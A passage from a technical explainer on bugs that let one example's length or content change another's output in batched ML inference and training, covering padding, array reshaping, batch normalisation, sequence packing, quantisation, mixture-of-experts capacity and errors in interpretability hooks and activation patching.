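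|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 756 | 755 | 9.63, 7.78, 7.19, 8.25 | not posted | A | not posted |
| 780 | 779 | 3.97, 3.80, 3.30, 5.31 | 22.25, 22.75, 23.63, 21.88 | D | C |
| 802 | 801 | 21.38, 20.88, 20.63, 20.25 | 21.38, 20.88, 20.63, 20.25 | A | A |
| 732 | 731 | 6.69, 6.81, 6.06, 7.16 | 22.75, 23.38, 24.25, 24.63 | D | D |

If the code padded on the left to the length of the longest prompt, the last real token was at position 801 in every row. Reading position `length - 1` would then have been correct for the 802-token row but 46, 22 and 70 tokens too early for the other three, so only the 802-token row would match its single run. This fits the log, where the four logits for the 802-token row are identical in both runs, while those for the 780- and 732-token rows are completely different. With right padding, `length - 1` would have been correct for every row, and all three of these rows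 should have matched their single runs.

The 732-token row still gives the letter D both times, so a check that compared only the chosen letters would have passed it.

The drop on MMLU is also about the right size. Suppose that in each batch of four the longest row keeps its normal accuracy of 47.3% and the other three do no better than guessing among four letters. The expected accuracy is then

$$\frac{47.3 + 3 \cdot 25}{4} = 30.6\%,$$

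which is close to the reported 29.7%. This assumes that long prompts are no harder than short ones and that only one row in each batch has the full length.

Left padding is still an inference, because the user never says which side the code padded. The final edit to the post says only that "prompt slicing was not correctly implemented". Each of the three prompts has the same number of real tokens in both logs, so the slicing error didn't change their length.

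### Gemma 2: a larger drop without a confirmed cause

In *Batch Inference causes degraded performance*, a user called tanliboy reported a much larger drop for Google's Gemma-2-9b-it on IFEval, run through the lm-evaluation-harness. IFEval tests whether answers obey instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. Prompt-level loose accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model follows every instruction when small formatting slips are ignored. It fell from 0.678 at a batch size of 1 to 0.046 at 32. The standard errors were 0.020 and 0.009, so chance can't explain the difference. Strict accuracy, which counts those slips, fell from 0.664 to the same 0.046, which suggests that formatting wasn't the problem.

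tanliboy suspected the sliding window. In every second layer of Gemma 2, each token can draw only on a limited number of the most recent tokens, as Hugging Face explains in its documentation, and the code has to cut the attention mask to fit. The closest confirmed bug is in Cyrilvallez (2025), in *Fix mask slicing for models with HybridCache*, a repair that covers Gemma 2. The code had cut the mask wrongly whenever a sequence was longer than the window, which led to "garbage generation when using padding". But nothing in the repair mentions IFEval, whose prompts are mostly short, so it isn't clear that the user's run would have triggered this bug.

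Other causes are possible. In *Default attention to eager implementation*, lysandre wrote for Hugging Face that most problems with Gemma 2 came from the faster attention routines the library used by default, and switched the default to a plainer one. In *nonsense response when bsz>1*, OliverNova found that with two prompts in a batch, the model seemed to ignore the second. That prompt was shorter, so it had padding.

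Two users of related models got NaN ("not a number") values when they padded inputs. In *Batch Inference*, dfrank got only NaN logits with left padding. With right padding, the results were far from those of single runs. In *Suggestion*, WillBankes avoided NaN by changing the number format, though Google ran the code from a related report and didn't see the problem. Left padding can cause NaN because the first padding token has no earlier tokens to attend to and the mask hides the padding token itself. If the code hides a position by setting its score to minus infinity, every score for that padding token is minus infinity, and turning the scores into weights means dividing zero by zero.

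Any of these could have produced the IFEval result, and tanliboy's post doesn't contain enough information to tell which one did. The comparison in the post changes the batch size and the padding together. Running one prompt alone with extra padding would have shown whether padding was enough to cause the drop.

### Gemma 4: one padding length in thirteen

In August 2026, the user atbolsh ran this experiment on a newer model, Gemma 4 12B, after noticing that it gave different answers about images in batched and single runs (*Bug Report*). In this model, the pieces of an image go directly into the language model without first passing through a separate vision component, according to Hugging Face's *Gemma4 Unified* (2026).

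atbolsh took a 282-token prompt with one image, ran it alone, and then ran it again with 13 different amounts of left padding, still as a batch of one. The script padded the mask along with the tokens, checked that the real tokens were unchanged, and computed the position numbers from the mask with the formula above. It then compared the logits for the next token with those of the unpadded run.

| Fillers added | Padded length | Largest change in any logit |
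|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 283 to 288 | 0.45 to 0.58 |
| 7 | 289 | 40.19 |
| 8, 9, 15, 16, 63, 64 | 290 to 346 | 0.41 to 0.70 |

The changes of up to 0.7 look like ordinary rounding in a low-precision number format. With seven padding tokens, the model's top prediction changed from "I" or "The" to a special token for audio, although the prompt contained no audio. The program removes special tokens from the text it displays, so the only visible symptom was a change in style. When asked which colours were in the image, the model answered in a full sentence without padding, but gave a list of coloured rectangles with padding. atbolsh said this looked like normal randomness in generated text.

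At first, atbolsh couldn't tell whether the cause was the seven fillers or the total length of 289. Further tests showed that the error occurs only when the padded length leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 32, as 289 does ($9 \cdot 32 + 1$). None of the other 12 lengths in the table leaves that remainder. Prompts without an image were unaffected at every length atbolsh tried. Google replied that it had reproduced the problem and passed it to an internal team, so this report is better supported than the ones on Gemma 2, but nobody in the thread explained the cause.

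The error also appeared when atbolsh batched the short prompt with a 289-token prompt, which again added seven fillers to the short one. Since the error occurs even without another prompt in the batch, the longer prompt matters here only because its length sets the padding. The longer prompt needed no filler and looked normal in the batch. But atbolsh compared it only with a single run of the same length, so the comparison could not reveal an error common to both runs.

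A test with one padding length would probably have missed this bug, because only one padded length in 32 fails if the lengths are spread evenly. A program that rounds every padded length up to a multiple of eight would never produce a failing length, so its tests would pass even though the model code is broken. Trying several lengths, as discussed in the section on invariance tests, makes the bug easier to catch, but thirteen lengths picked at random would include a failing one only about a third of the time. Testing 32 consecutive lengths would always include one.

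## How does one example's content change another example's output?

Padding lets one example's length affect the output of another in the same batch. An example's content can affect another's output only if some step in the computation combines values from different examples. Most steps in a neural network process each example separately, so a programmer can usually trace a content leak to one line of code, one layer or one setting.

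### Reshaping an array instead of transposing it

Suppose a batch holds two examples with three steps each and one value per step, so the array has the rows $a_1, a_2, a_3$ and $b_1, b_2, b_3$. Some layers expect one row per step and one column per example, so the code has to turn two rows of three into three rows of two. Transposing the array does this correctly. Reshaping also produces three rows of two, but it pairs the values in the order they are stored in memory.

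| Row | Transposed | Reshaped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a_1, b_1$ | $a_1, a_2$ |
| 2 | $a_2, b_2$ | $a_3, b_1$ |
| 3 | $a_3, b_3$ | $b_2, b_3$ |

If an array stores examples $a$ and $b$ as rows of three steps each, transposing it puts all of example $a$ in the left column, while reshaping it to the same dimensions puts $a_1$, $a_3$ and $b_2$ there. A recurrent network reads down each column one step at a time, updating an internal state as it goes, so after the reshape its output for example $a$ depends on $b_2$ and not on $a_2$. Checking the array's shape doesn't catch this error, because both operations give three rows and two columns. A trial run with one example doesn't catch it either, because transposing and reshaping a single row give the same column.

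Reshaping an array instead of transposing it can mix examples in the columns even when each row contains values from only one example. In *Are these operations fundamentally different?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user compared the two operations on an array whose rows, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, 7, represent two examples. Reshaping gives the rows (0, 1), (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 7), so the left column is 0, 2, 4, 6, which contains half of each example. Transposing gives the correct left column, 0, 1, 2, 3.

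A forum user reported in *Do not use view() or reshape() to swap dimensions of tensors!* that many GitHub projects swap dimensions this way when they feed data to recurrent networks. People typically complain that the network runs but doesn't learn properly. Someone who had struggled with the problem for six months replied to ask how to handle a flat list of outputs from an image encoder. If the list holds one sequence after another, the code can safely reshape it to (sequences, steps, values). Reshaping it directly to (steps, sequences, values) mixes the sequences, so to get that layout the code should do the safe reshape first and then transpose the first two dimensions.

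### Layers that use the wrong axis

Code can also pass an unchanged array to a layer that reads the examples from a different axis. By default, PyTorch's transformer layers take input in the order (sequence, batch, feature), although its data-loading tools put the batch first. According to a post in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention for ML Framework Developers*, PyTorch's older recurrent layers used this order because NVIDIA's fast routines did, and PyTorch kept it in the transformer layers for consistency.

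*Pytorch transformer expected input* describes code meant to let the 15 objects in each video frame attend to one another. The input contained four examples of 300 frames each, and the code merged the examples and frames into one axis of 1,200. The attention weights should have formed a 15-by-15 square for each frame, but their shape was 1,200 by 1,200 by 15. Each object had apparently attended to the object with the same number in all 1,200 frames, 900 of which belonged to other examples. The output had the expected shape, but printing the shape of the attention weights showed the error.

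Setting the layer to expect the batch first doesn't always keep examples separate. In *nn.TransformerEncoderLayer output changes with batch size*, a user chose that setting and passed in 128 vectors of 1,024 numbers. The array had only two dimensions, so the layer treated it as a single sequence of 128 steps, and every vector attended to all the others. The outputs for the first two vectors differed by about 0.18 on average from the outputs when those two were run without the other 126. The user had fixed the random seeds, turned off dropout (the random zeroing of values during training) and used 64-bit numbers, so neither randomness nor rounding could explain the difference. A reply pointed out the missing dimension.

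Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, has the same weakness. It should divide by a sum over the classes of one example. If the code gives it the batch axis instead, it divides by a sum over the examples for one class. For the three film reviews, this gives:

| Review | Correct probabilities (negative, positive) | Softmax over the batch axis |
|---|---|---|
| loved it | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.06, 0.80 |
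| dull and far too long | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.61, 0.05 |
| not bad at all | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.33, 0.15 |

The larger number in each row is still in the same place, so the accuracy doesn't change. But if a scathing review with logits of 3.0 and −3.0 replaces "loved it", the numbers for "not bad at all" become 0.07 and 0.71, and its prediction flips to positive. Checking that each row adds up to 1 would catch this error, since here the columns do instead.

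### Batch normalisation in training mode

In training mode, batch normalisation replaces a value $x_i$ with

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that value over the batch and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (The layer then applies a learned scale and shift, which are the same for every example.) New PyTorch models start in training mode, and if the programmer forgets to switch to the fixed statistics of evaluation mode, the layer goes on using those of each test batch.

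In a batch of two examples with the values 2 and 6, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so a batch normalization layer changes the values to −1 and 1. If an example with the value −2 replaces the one with 6, the mean falls to 0, the standard deviation stays at 2, and the unchanged example's normalized value goes from −1 to 1. Any two different values become −1 and 1, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, so the layer preserves only which example had the larger value. With a fixed mean of 0 and standard deviation of 2, the value 2 would become 1 regardless of the other example's value. The effect is usually weaker in image models, where the layer averages over pixels as well as examples.

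Subtracting the batch mean from a batch of one can leave only zeros, because a single value is its own mean. Irpan describes this happening in a blog post about a reinforcement learning project. The code passed in one state at a time with the model in training mode, so the model always received zeros. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot between runs anyway, and finding the cause took a few days. A few months later, an intern reused Irpan's code to load saved models and had the same problem, because the loading tool restored each model in training mode. They spent at least six hours finding the cause and then had to rerun all their experiments.

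Switching to evaluation mode makes the outputs independent again, but they can still be wrong. In another of Irpan's projects, one version of a model normalised two datasets separately during training but kept a single set of running averages for both. At test time, the layer normalised each example with a blend of the two datasets' statistics, which the model hadn't seen in training. Irpan noticed the problem only because he had written the same model twice, and this version's accuracy was consistently 2% lower than the other's, which was trained on mixed batches.

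### Test examples that share statistics

Some published results depend on test examples sharing information. In few-shot classification, a model adapts to new classes from a handful of training images and then classifies test images. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) introduced a few-shot method called Reptile and evaluated it in two ways. In the first, called transduction, the model classified all the test images at once, so they shared information through batch normalisation. In the second, the batch normalisation statistics came from the training images and a single test image. The table shows accuracy on Mini-ImageNet with five classes and one or five training images per class.

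| Method | Test images share statistics | One image per class | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | yes | 48.70% | 63.11% |
| Reptile | no | 47.07% | 62.74% |
| Reptile | yes | 49.97% | 65.99% |

The figures for MAML, an earlier method, are the published ones, which used transduction. Reptile looks slightly worse than MAML when its test images are processed separately and better when they share statistics. The 2.9-point difference with five images is well outside the margins of error, but the other differences from MAML are smaller than MAML's margin. Sharing also raised Reptile's accuracy in all four settings on a second dataset, Omniglot. One possible reason is that each test set held one image of every class, so the batch mean was a balanced reference point. A user classifying a single image wouldn't have this advantage.

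Classifying the images as a group is a different task from classifying each one separately, and it is a bug only if the researcher didn't intend it. *TaskNorm* (2020) reports that many later methods copied the practice from MAML and argues that papers should label such results as transductive.

Models can learn to exploit information that leaks between examples. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, trained an image model without labels by having it match two altered versions of the same image among many others. They split each batch of 256 images over eight processors, and each processor normalised its own share. The two versions of an image went to the same processor, so the statistics of that share acted as a "signature" that narrowed down where the match was. Accuracy on the matching task soon passed 99.9%, but a simple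 classifier using the learned features became less accurate.

To fix this, He and colleagues shuffled one set of versions before distributing it and restored the order afterwards. Each output still depended on its neighbours, but the two versions of an image no longer shared the same neighbours, so the model could no longer infer the answer from the statistics. The reordering has to use the correct inverse of the shuffle. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) lists other remedies, such as computing the statistics across all processors or using moving averages in one half of the model.

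### Packing several examples into one row

Packing saves the work that padding wastes by putting several short examples in one row. Krell, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination*, found that half of the tokens in BERT's Wikipedia training data were padding when the rows were 512 tokens long. But attention normally connects all the tokens in a row, so the code has to block it between examples. It does this with a square mask, in which each token has a row of its own. For "loved it" and "not bad at all" in one row, the mask is:

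| | loved | it | not | bad | at | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| loved | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bad | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| at | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| all | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ones form a block for each example along the diagonal, which is why programmers call the mask block-diagonal. The position numbers also have to restart at 0 for each example, giving 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3. If they run from 0 to 5, the second review's position numbers depend on the first review's length, though not on its words.

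When Krell and colleagues trained BERT on packed rows without these changes, accuracy was drastically worse and longer training didn't help. With the mask but without the position reset, accuracy stalled at 71.8%, just short of the 72.1% target. Many earlier models separated packed texts only with a special token, which marks the boundary but doesn't stop attention from crossing it.

Training may tolerate some mixing between examples. McCormick (2026) notes that Andrej Karpathy's experiments with nanochat, a small language-model project, suggest that attention between unrelated documents matters little in practice. Evaluation is stricter because each score should describe the model's response to one example. Even if mixing has a small effect on average, it could change the results for individual examples a lot.

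In a decoder-only model, a missing block-diagonal mask affects only the later examples in a row, because tokens can't attend to those after them. "Loved it" would keep its correct output, but "not bad at all" would not. This assumes that the code stops later tokens from affecting earlier ones. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) reports a defect in the code of two language models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, that let later tokens do so. In one comparison, changing later tokens altered earlier results by up to 0.011, and a patch reduced the change to exactly zero. The tests used single sequences, but in a packed row the same defect could presumably carry content from a later example to an earlier one.

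IBM Research's *Improving Hugging Face training efficiency through packing with flash attention* describes a packing error in earlier versions of Hugging Face's library. When they used Flash Attention 2, a fast routine for computing attention, they ignored the boundaries between packed examples, so the examples attended to one another. The fix works out the boundaries from the position numbers and passes them to the routine as running totals of the examples' lengths, which would be 0, 2 and 6 for the two reviews. With the fix, three models had the same validation loss whether they trained on packed or padded data.

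This makes the position numbers more important than in BERT, because a missing reset now also removes the boundary. Bakshi (2025), in *Understanding Sequence Packing*, traced the code with print statements and found that without position numbers, the library called the wrong Flash Attention function and returned incorrect outputs and losses. Hugging Face's *Padding-free training* explains that the library infers boundaries from position numbers only when the batch has a single row, so code that packs examples into several rows can't rely on it. The guide recommends supplying the boundaries directly. The routines don't check for missing boundaries, because a check would interfere with PyTorch's tool for speeding up models, so they "quietly treat the whole batch as one sequence" when none are supplied.

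### Quantisation with one scale for the whole batch

Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. Eight bits can represent 256 levels, so the code has to choose how far apart the levels are. Dynamic quantisation makes this choice while the model runs, from the values it finds. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*, give the standard formulas for 8-bit integers:

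$$\text{scale} = \frac{\max - \min}{255}, \qquad \text{zero point} = -\text{round}\left(\frac{\min}{\text{scale}}\right).$$

The code divides each value by the scale, adds the zero point and rounds to the nearest integer from 0 to 255. If it calculates the scale from the maximum and minimum over the whole batch, each example can affect the scale used for the others.

Suppose the values in a batch range from 0 to 1. The scale is 1/255, and 0.33 becomes level 84, which represents 0.329. If another example in the batch extends the range to 10, the scale is ten times larger and 0.33 becomes level 8, which represents 0.314. The value 0.32 also becomes level 8, so later layers receive the same number for both. Another example has this effect only if it changes the batch's maximum or minimum. Replacing one ordinary text with another might not change the scale in a given layer, but a text that produces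 one very large activation changes the rounding for the whole batch.

Foerster and colleagues surveyed common software in April 2026 to see how it sets the scale. "Default" in the table means that turning on that kind of quantisation is enough to get this behaviour.

| Software | Kind of quantisation | Scale covers | Default or option |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 8-bit floating point, applied while serving | whole batch | default |
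| ONNX Runtime | `quantize_dynamic()` | whole batch | default |
| PyTorch | general quantisation tools | whole batch | default |
| SGLang | 8-bit floating point, per-tensor setting | whole batch | option |
| SGLang | 8-bit floating point, per-row setting | one token | option |
| SGLang | `int8dq` and `w8a8` modes | one token | default |
| vLLM | models prepared with llm-compressor | one token | default |
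| DeepSpeed | ZeroQuant | one token | default |

Using a separate quantisation scale for each token removes the dependence on other examples. It also tends to be more accurate, and can be faster on modern graphics processors because it avoids searching the whole batch for the largest value. Quantising only the model's weights also removes the dependence, as do fixed scales, which some software computes in advance from sample data. Two researchers may therefore both report that they ran a model "in 8 bits with vLLM" when examples could affect each other's outputs in only one of their evaluations.

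### Experts with limited room

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Some models limit how many tokens an expert accepts, so that no processor gets too much work. In code published with *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025), the limit is

$$C = \left\lfloor \frac{\gamma N k}{E} \right\rfloor,$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the group, $k$ is the number of experts per token, $E$ is the number of experts and $\gamma$ is a capacity factor that the programmer sets. With 8 tokens, one expert per token, 4 experts and $\gamma = 1$, each expert has room for two tokens.

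Suppose two examples of four tokens each share a group, and expert 3 has room for two tokens. The router sends it one token from the first example, with a score of 0.6. If the router also sends it at most one token from the second example, the first example's token fits. If it sends two, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7, they fill the expert, and the layer drops the first example's token, which continues to the next layer without that expert's contribution.

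The code in *Capacity-Aware Inference* keeps the tokens with the highest scores, while *OpenMoE* (2024) describes a model that fills its experts in token order and drops later tokens once an expert is full. If the router tends to send line breaks to one expert, a text that opens with many of them can fill that expert and leave no room for later tokens. When a group spans several examples, filling experts in order makes an example's output depend on its position in the batch as well as on the other examples in the group.

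In *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) conclude that such a model is deterministic for a whole batch but not for a single sequence. Running an example alone doesn't remove the limit. With only four tokens in the group, $C$ falls to 1, so two tokens from the same example can compete for one place. Puigcerver and colleagues avoid this competition by giving the experts weighted averages of the tokens in one sequence. *Mixture of Tokens* (2023) also averages tokens, but it groups tokens that have the same position in different sequences, so each example's output depends on the other examples in its group even when the code is correct.

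### State left over from an earlier example

An example can affect another in a later batch if the model keeps information between batches. Suppose a recurrent model updates its state by halving it and adding the new input, and the next example consists of two inputs of 1. Starting from zero, the states are 1 and 1.5. If the previous example left a state of 4 and the code doesn't clear it, the states are 3 and 2.5 instead. The error halves at each step, so it affects short examples more than long ones.

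Some recent language models, such as Qwen3.5, have layers of this kind. Qwen3.5 uses linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. *Padding-Free Training*, documentation for the twinkle-kit training library, warns that the original code for these layers does not reset the summary between packed examples, which the library patches. According to Hugging Face's guide, these layers ignore the position numbers that mark boundaries for ordinary attention, so the code has to supply the boundaries separately. It also needs the right add-on packages. Without those packages, the model switches to slower code that ignores the boundaries, so the same script can mix examples on one computer but not on another.

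Ordinary language models also keep state while they generate text, in a cache of values for the tokens they have already processed. In speculative decoding, the code must keep this cache, the mask and the position numbers consistent with one another. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* found errors in earlier systems that appeared only with more than one example in the batch, because they came from misalignment between rows.

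Evaluations that train the model briefly on each test task can leak information through the optimiser, which adjusts the weights. Nichol and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which keeps running statistics of earlier adjustments. They saved these statistics before evaluating on the test set and restored them afterwards "to avoid information leakage". Batch normalisation in training mode has a similar side effect because every test batch updates its running averages. Switching to evaluation mode halfway through a run stops further updates but keeps the changes from earlier test batches.

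A batch size of one doesn't prevent leaks from one batch to the next. To get a clean result for comparison, the researcher has to reset the state or reload the model before each example.

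## What goes wrong in interpretability code in particular?

Interpretability code usually accesses a model's activations through a hook, a function that the programmer attaches to a layer and that runs every time the layer runs. A hook can save the layer's output or change it before the next layer uses it. Libraries such as TransformerLens provide ready-made hooks for many families of language models.

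Researchers use saved activations to train small classifiers called probes. If a probe can tell from the activations whether a review is positive, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether it does by copying an activation from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, explains patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The code runs the first prompt (the source) and saves its activations, then runs the second (the target) to get its normal answer. It then runs the target again, replacing one of its activations with the corresponding one from the source. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the location.

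Probing code has to pair each activation with its own label. Patching code has more to align, because it has to match each target with its source and then edit the right row, token and layer.

### Saved activations with the wrong label or text

A recording hook often appends each batch's activations to a list, and the code collects the labels separately. If the code goes through a shuffling data loader once for the activations and again for the labels, the two end up in different orders. A sentiment probe trained on them then does no better than chance, and the researcher may conclude that the model doesn't represent sentiment. A partial mismatch is harder to notice. If half the activations keep their own labels and the rest get random ones, three quarters of the labels are correct when there are two balanced classes. A probe that detects sentiment perfectly would then score 75%, as if the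 model encoded sentiment only weakly.

Tests of the model alone don't reveal this error. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking PyTorch models before training, examines nine silent bugs from an earlier collection. Such a tool can't detect six of them, including one that shuffles inputs and labels independently.

A hook also records every pass through the model, including any the programmer didn't have in mind. A trial batch before the main loop leaves extra activations at the start of the list and shifts all the others by one batch. In *Hook_output seems to be missing last batch of training data*, a fastai user had too few activations, 1,792 for 1,822 training items. The loader had produced 28 batches of 64, which is 1,792 items, so it had probably discarded an incomplete batch of 30 that never reached the hook. Cutting the labels to 1,792 would make the lengths equal, but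 the pairs would still be wrong if the loader had also shuffled the items.

Some research, such as work with sparse autoencoders, needs a separate activation for each token. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features. Researchers read the texts that activate each feature most, then name it. The training code usually pools token activations from many texts and shuffles them. Training doesn't use the source of each activation, but researchers need it to name the features. The three film reviews give 11 token activations. If the code shuffles these but leaves the list of tokens in its original order, it may match a feature that responds to "bad" with the token "long", and a researcher might decide that the feature detects length. The identifier that stays with each activation therefore has to include both a text number and a token position.

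Padding can distort averages over tokens. Suppose one number in an activation is 4 at "loved", 2 at "it" and −1 at each of three padding tokens. Its average is 3 over the review's two tokens, but 0.6 over all five. If positive reviews tend to be shorter, they also tend to have more padding, so a probe trained on these averages can separate positive from negative reviews by length, without any information about sentiment.

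Code that updates an average one example at a time can also give some examples too much weight. The usual formula adds $(x-m)/n$ to the average $m$ for each new value $x$, where $n$ is the number of examples so far. If $n$ is the batch number instead, each example in the first batch overwrites the one before it. With values 4 and 0 in the first batch and 2 and 2 in the second, the true average is 2, but the code returns 1.5. Researchers sometimes replace an activation with its average to see whether the model depends on it, so an error in the average changes the result of that experiment.

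### When the first index stops meaning the example

The activations for a batch usually form an array with the dimensions (example, position, feature), where a feature is one of the numbers that make up an activation. With this order, `acts[:, -1]` returns the last token of every example. If the order is (position, example, feature), the same code returns every token of the last example. The shape of the result reveals the mistake unless the batch size equals the padded length. With 32 texts of 32 tokens each, the code would train a probe on 32 tokens of one text, with the labels of 32 different texts.

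The meaning of an index can also change within one library. In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, a listing of the code that stores activations, a function removes the batch axis when there is only one prompt. Index 0 then refers to the first token instead of the first prompt.

The best-documented case comes from an update to Hugging Face's Transformers library. Before version 4.54, the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned a tuple with an array as its first item. Since then, they have returned the array directly. In *nnterp*, which presents a library that gives different models the same interface for interpretability work, Dumas (2025) writes that the change "caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments".

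The paper doesn't describe those bugs, but they could arise from code written for the older version, which used `output[0]` to take the array out of the tuple. When the output is already an array, the same expression selects only the first example. The table shows the effect for four examples of five tokens each, with 768 features.

| Code | Tuple | Array |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | all four examples, shape (4, 5, 768) | the first example, shape (5, 768) |
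| `output[0][:, -1]` | the last token of every example, shape (4, 768) | the last feature of every token in the first example, shape (5,) |

A patch that uses `output[0][:, -1]` both to save and to replace activations still runs after the update, but it changes only five numbers in the first example and nothing in the other three. The researcher may therefore conclude that the layer doesn't matter. The line `output[0][:] += v`, meant to add a vector to every activation, now changes only the first example, which reduces the average effect over the batch to a quarter of what it should be.

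nnterp now runs several tests whenever it loads a model. They check that layer outputs have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities add up to 1, and that edits affect the output. Dumas reports that these tests caught the change in Transformers on the first day. They are "sanity checks rather than formal correctness guarantees", and an edit to the wrong example would pass a test that only looks for some change in the output. The documentation for nnterp treats successful loading as a sign that a model is probably working correctly. That is fair for the library, but loading a model can't test how a researcher's own script pairs prompts.

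### Edits to the wrong row, token or run

Code can patch several positions in one pass by making a copy of the target prompt for each position and patching a different position in each copy. For copy `k`, the correct line is `acts[k, k] = donor[k]`. If the programmer writes `acts[:, k]` instead, every copy receives every patch. All the copies then give the donor prompt's answer, and the researcher may conclude that each position carries the information by itself.

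Patching can also copy an activation between tokens with different roles. If each word is one token, "The Eiffel Tower is in" has five tokens and "The Colosseum is in" has four. Counting from 0, position 3 is "is" in the first prompt and "in" in the second. Counting from the end aligns "is" with "is" and "in" with "in", but not the names. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) pads one prompt to the length of the other in some experiments, which makes the arrays the same length but doesn't ensure that matching words line up. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends symmetric token replacement, which swaps key tokens for similar ones and keeps the length the same.

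A position number can refer to different tokens in different libraries. *pyvene* (2024), which introduces a library for editing a model's activations, gives an example that changes location 3 in "The capital of Spain is" and calls it the third token. If locations count from 0, as they do in PyTorch, location 3 is the fourth word, "Spain". TransformerLens normally adds a start marker to the prompt, which would make position 3 "of". A proposal in Ecosyste.ms' *Issues*, a list of TransformerLens bug reports and proposed changes, would leave the marker out for Qwen models, so the right position can also depend on the model and the library version.

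Edits can persist after the run they were meant for, because PyTorch keeps a hook in place until the code removes it. Suppose a loop attaches a new hook for each batch, each hook adds 2 to an activation, and the loop never removes them. The first batch gets 2, the second gets 4, and the third gets 6, so the average edit over the three batches is twice what the researcher intended. If an error interrupts the code before it removes a hook, the next "unpatched" run in the same session still contains the patch.

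When a model generates text, a hook runs once for the prompt and again for each new token. The patching code in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of how well models follow instructions, therefore changes activations only when the input is longer than one token. Without this check, the code would copy the saved prompt activations onto every token the model generated.

### Two prompt pairs with swapped donors

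The source of a patch, also called its donor, can end up paired with the wrong target if the code sorts the source and target prompts by length separately, or shuffles them separately. Python loops can cause the same mistake. A hook created inside a loop looks up the loop variable when the hook runs, so if the code creates all the hooks first and runs them later, they may all use the last donor.

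Suppose a researcher has two prompt pairs. "The Louvre is in" is the donor for "The Colosseum is in", and "The Reichstag is in" is the donor for "The Prado is in". The code copies the last token's activation at one layer from each donor into its target, then measures the logit difference, which is the logit of the donor's city minus the logit of the target's city. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) generally prefer the logit difference when measures disagree. The logits in this example are made up.

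| Target | Difference | Target alone | Intended donor alone | Patched from intended donor | Patched from swapped donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | Paris − Rome | 10 − 16 = −6 | 16 − 10 = 6 | 15 − 11 = 4 | 11 − 11 = 0 |
| The Prado is in | Berlin − Madrid | 9 − 16 = −7 | 15 − 10 = 5 | 14 − 10 = 4 | 9 − 11 = −2 |

To compare prompts, researchers often divide the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, suggests. If $d$ is the logit difference, the score is

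$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{target}}}{d_{\text{donor}} - d_{\text{target}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it reproduced the donor's logit difference. With the intended donors, the scores are 0.83 and 0.92 (average 0.88). With the swapped donors, they are 0.50 and 0.42 (average 0.46). A researcher who saw only the second average could report that this layer carries about half the information about location.

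The effect stays above zero because any other landmark's activation removes information about the Colosseum. Rome's logit falls by 5, while Paris's rises by only 1. In the other pair, Madrid's logit falls by 5 and Berlin's doesn't change. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model, because the damage lowers the logit of the target's original answer. They recommend checking the individual logits, which would make this result look suspicious. Printing the model's top answer would help more, since the model would probably now answer the Colosseum prompt with "Berlin".

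Testing many layers might not expose the swap either. The wrong donor also has its largest effect in the layers where the location matters, so a graph of the scores could peak at the right layers but be too low.

### Checks for patching and recording code

One simple check is to run a prompt, save its activations, and run it again with those activations patched in. This self-patch must leave the output unchanged, apart from rounding. The check catches code that copies from the wrong row or position, or that reads an array in one layout and writes it in another. It misses a hook that does nothing. It also misses code that sorts sources and targets separately, because in a self-patch both lists contain the same prompts and end up in the same order.

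A full patch tests whether the code transfers a donor's activations correctly. A transformer keeps a running total for each token, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. If the code replaces the residual stream at every position after one layer with the donor's, the later layers receive the same input as in the donor run, so the output must match the donor's. The test requires that the two prompts have the same length, mask and position numbers, and that the model passes no information to later layers by another route.

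For the swapped pairs, a full patch would give the Colosseum prompt the Reichstag prompt's logits, with "Berlin" ranked first. To detect the swap, the researcher has to compare the result with a fresh run of the intended donor, "The Louvre is in". Comparing it with the activations that the code selected as the donor would repeat the pairing error, so the check would pass. Using the same donor in every row would also hide the error.

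Neither check would catch the `acts[:, k]` mistake. In a self-patch, all the copies receive their own activations, and a full patch is supposed to change every position. To catch it, the researcher can patch one position in one row, save the layer's output after the edit, and compare it with the unpatched output. Only that position in that row should differ.

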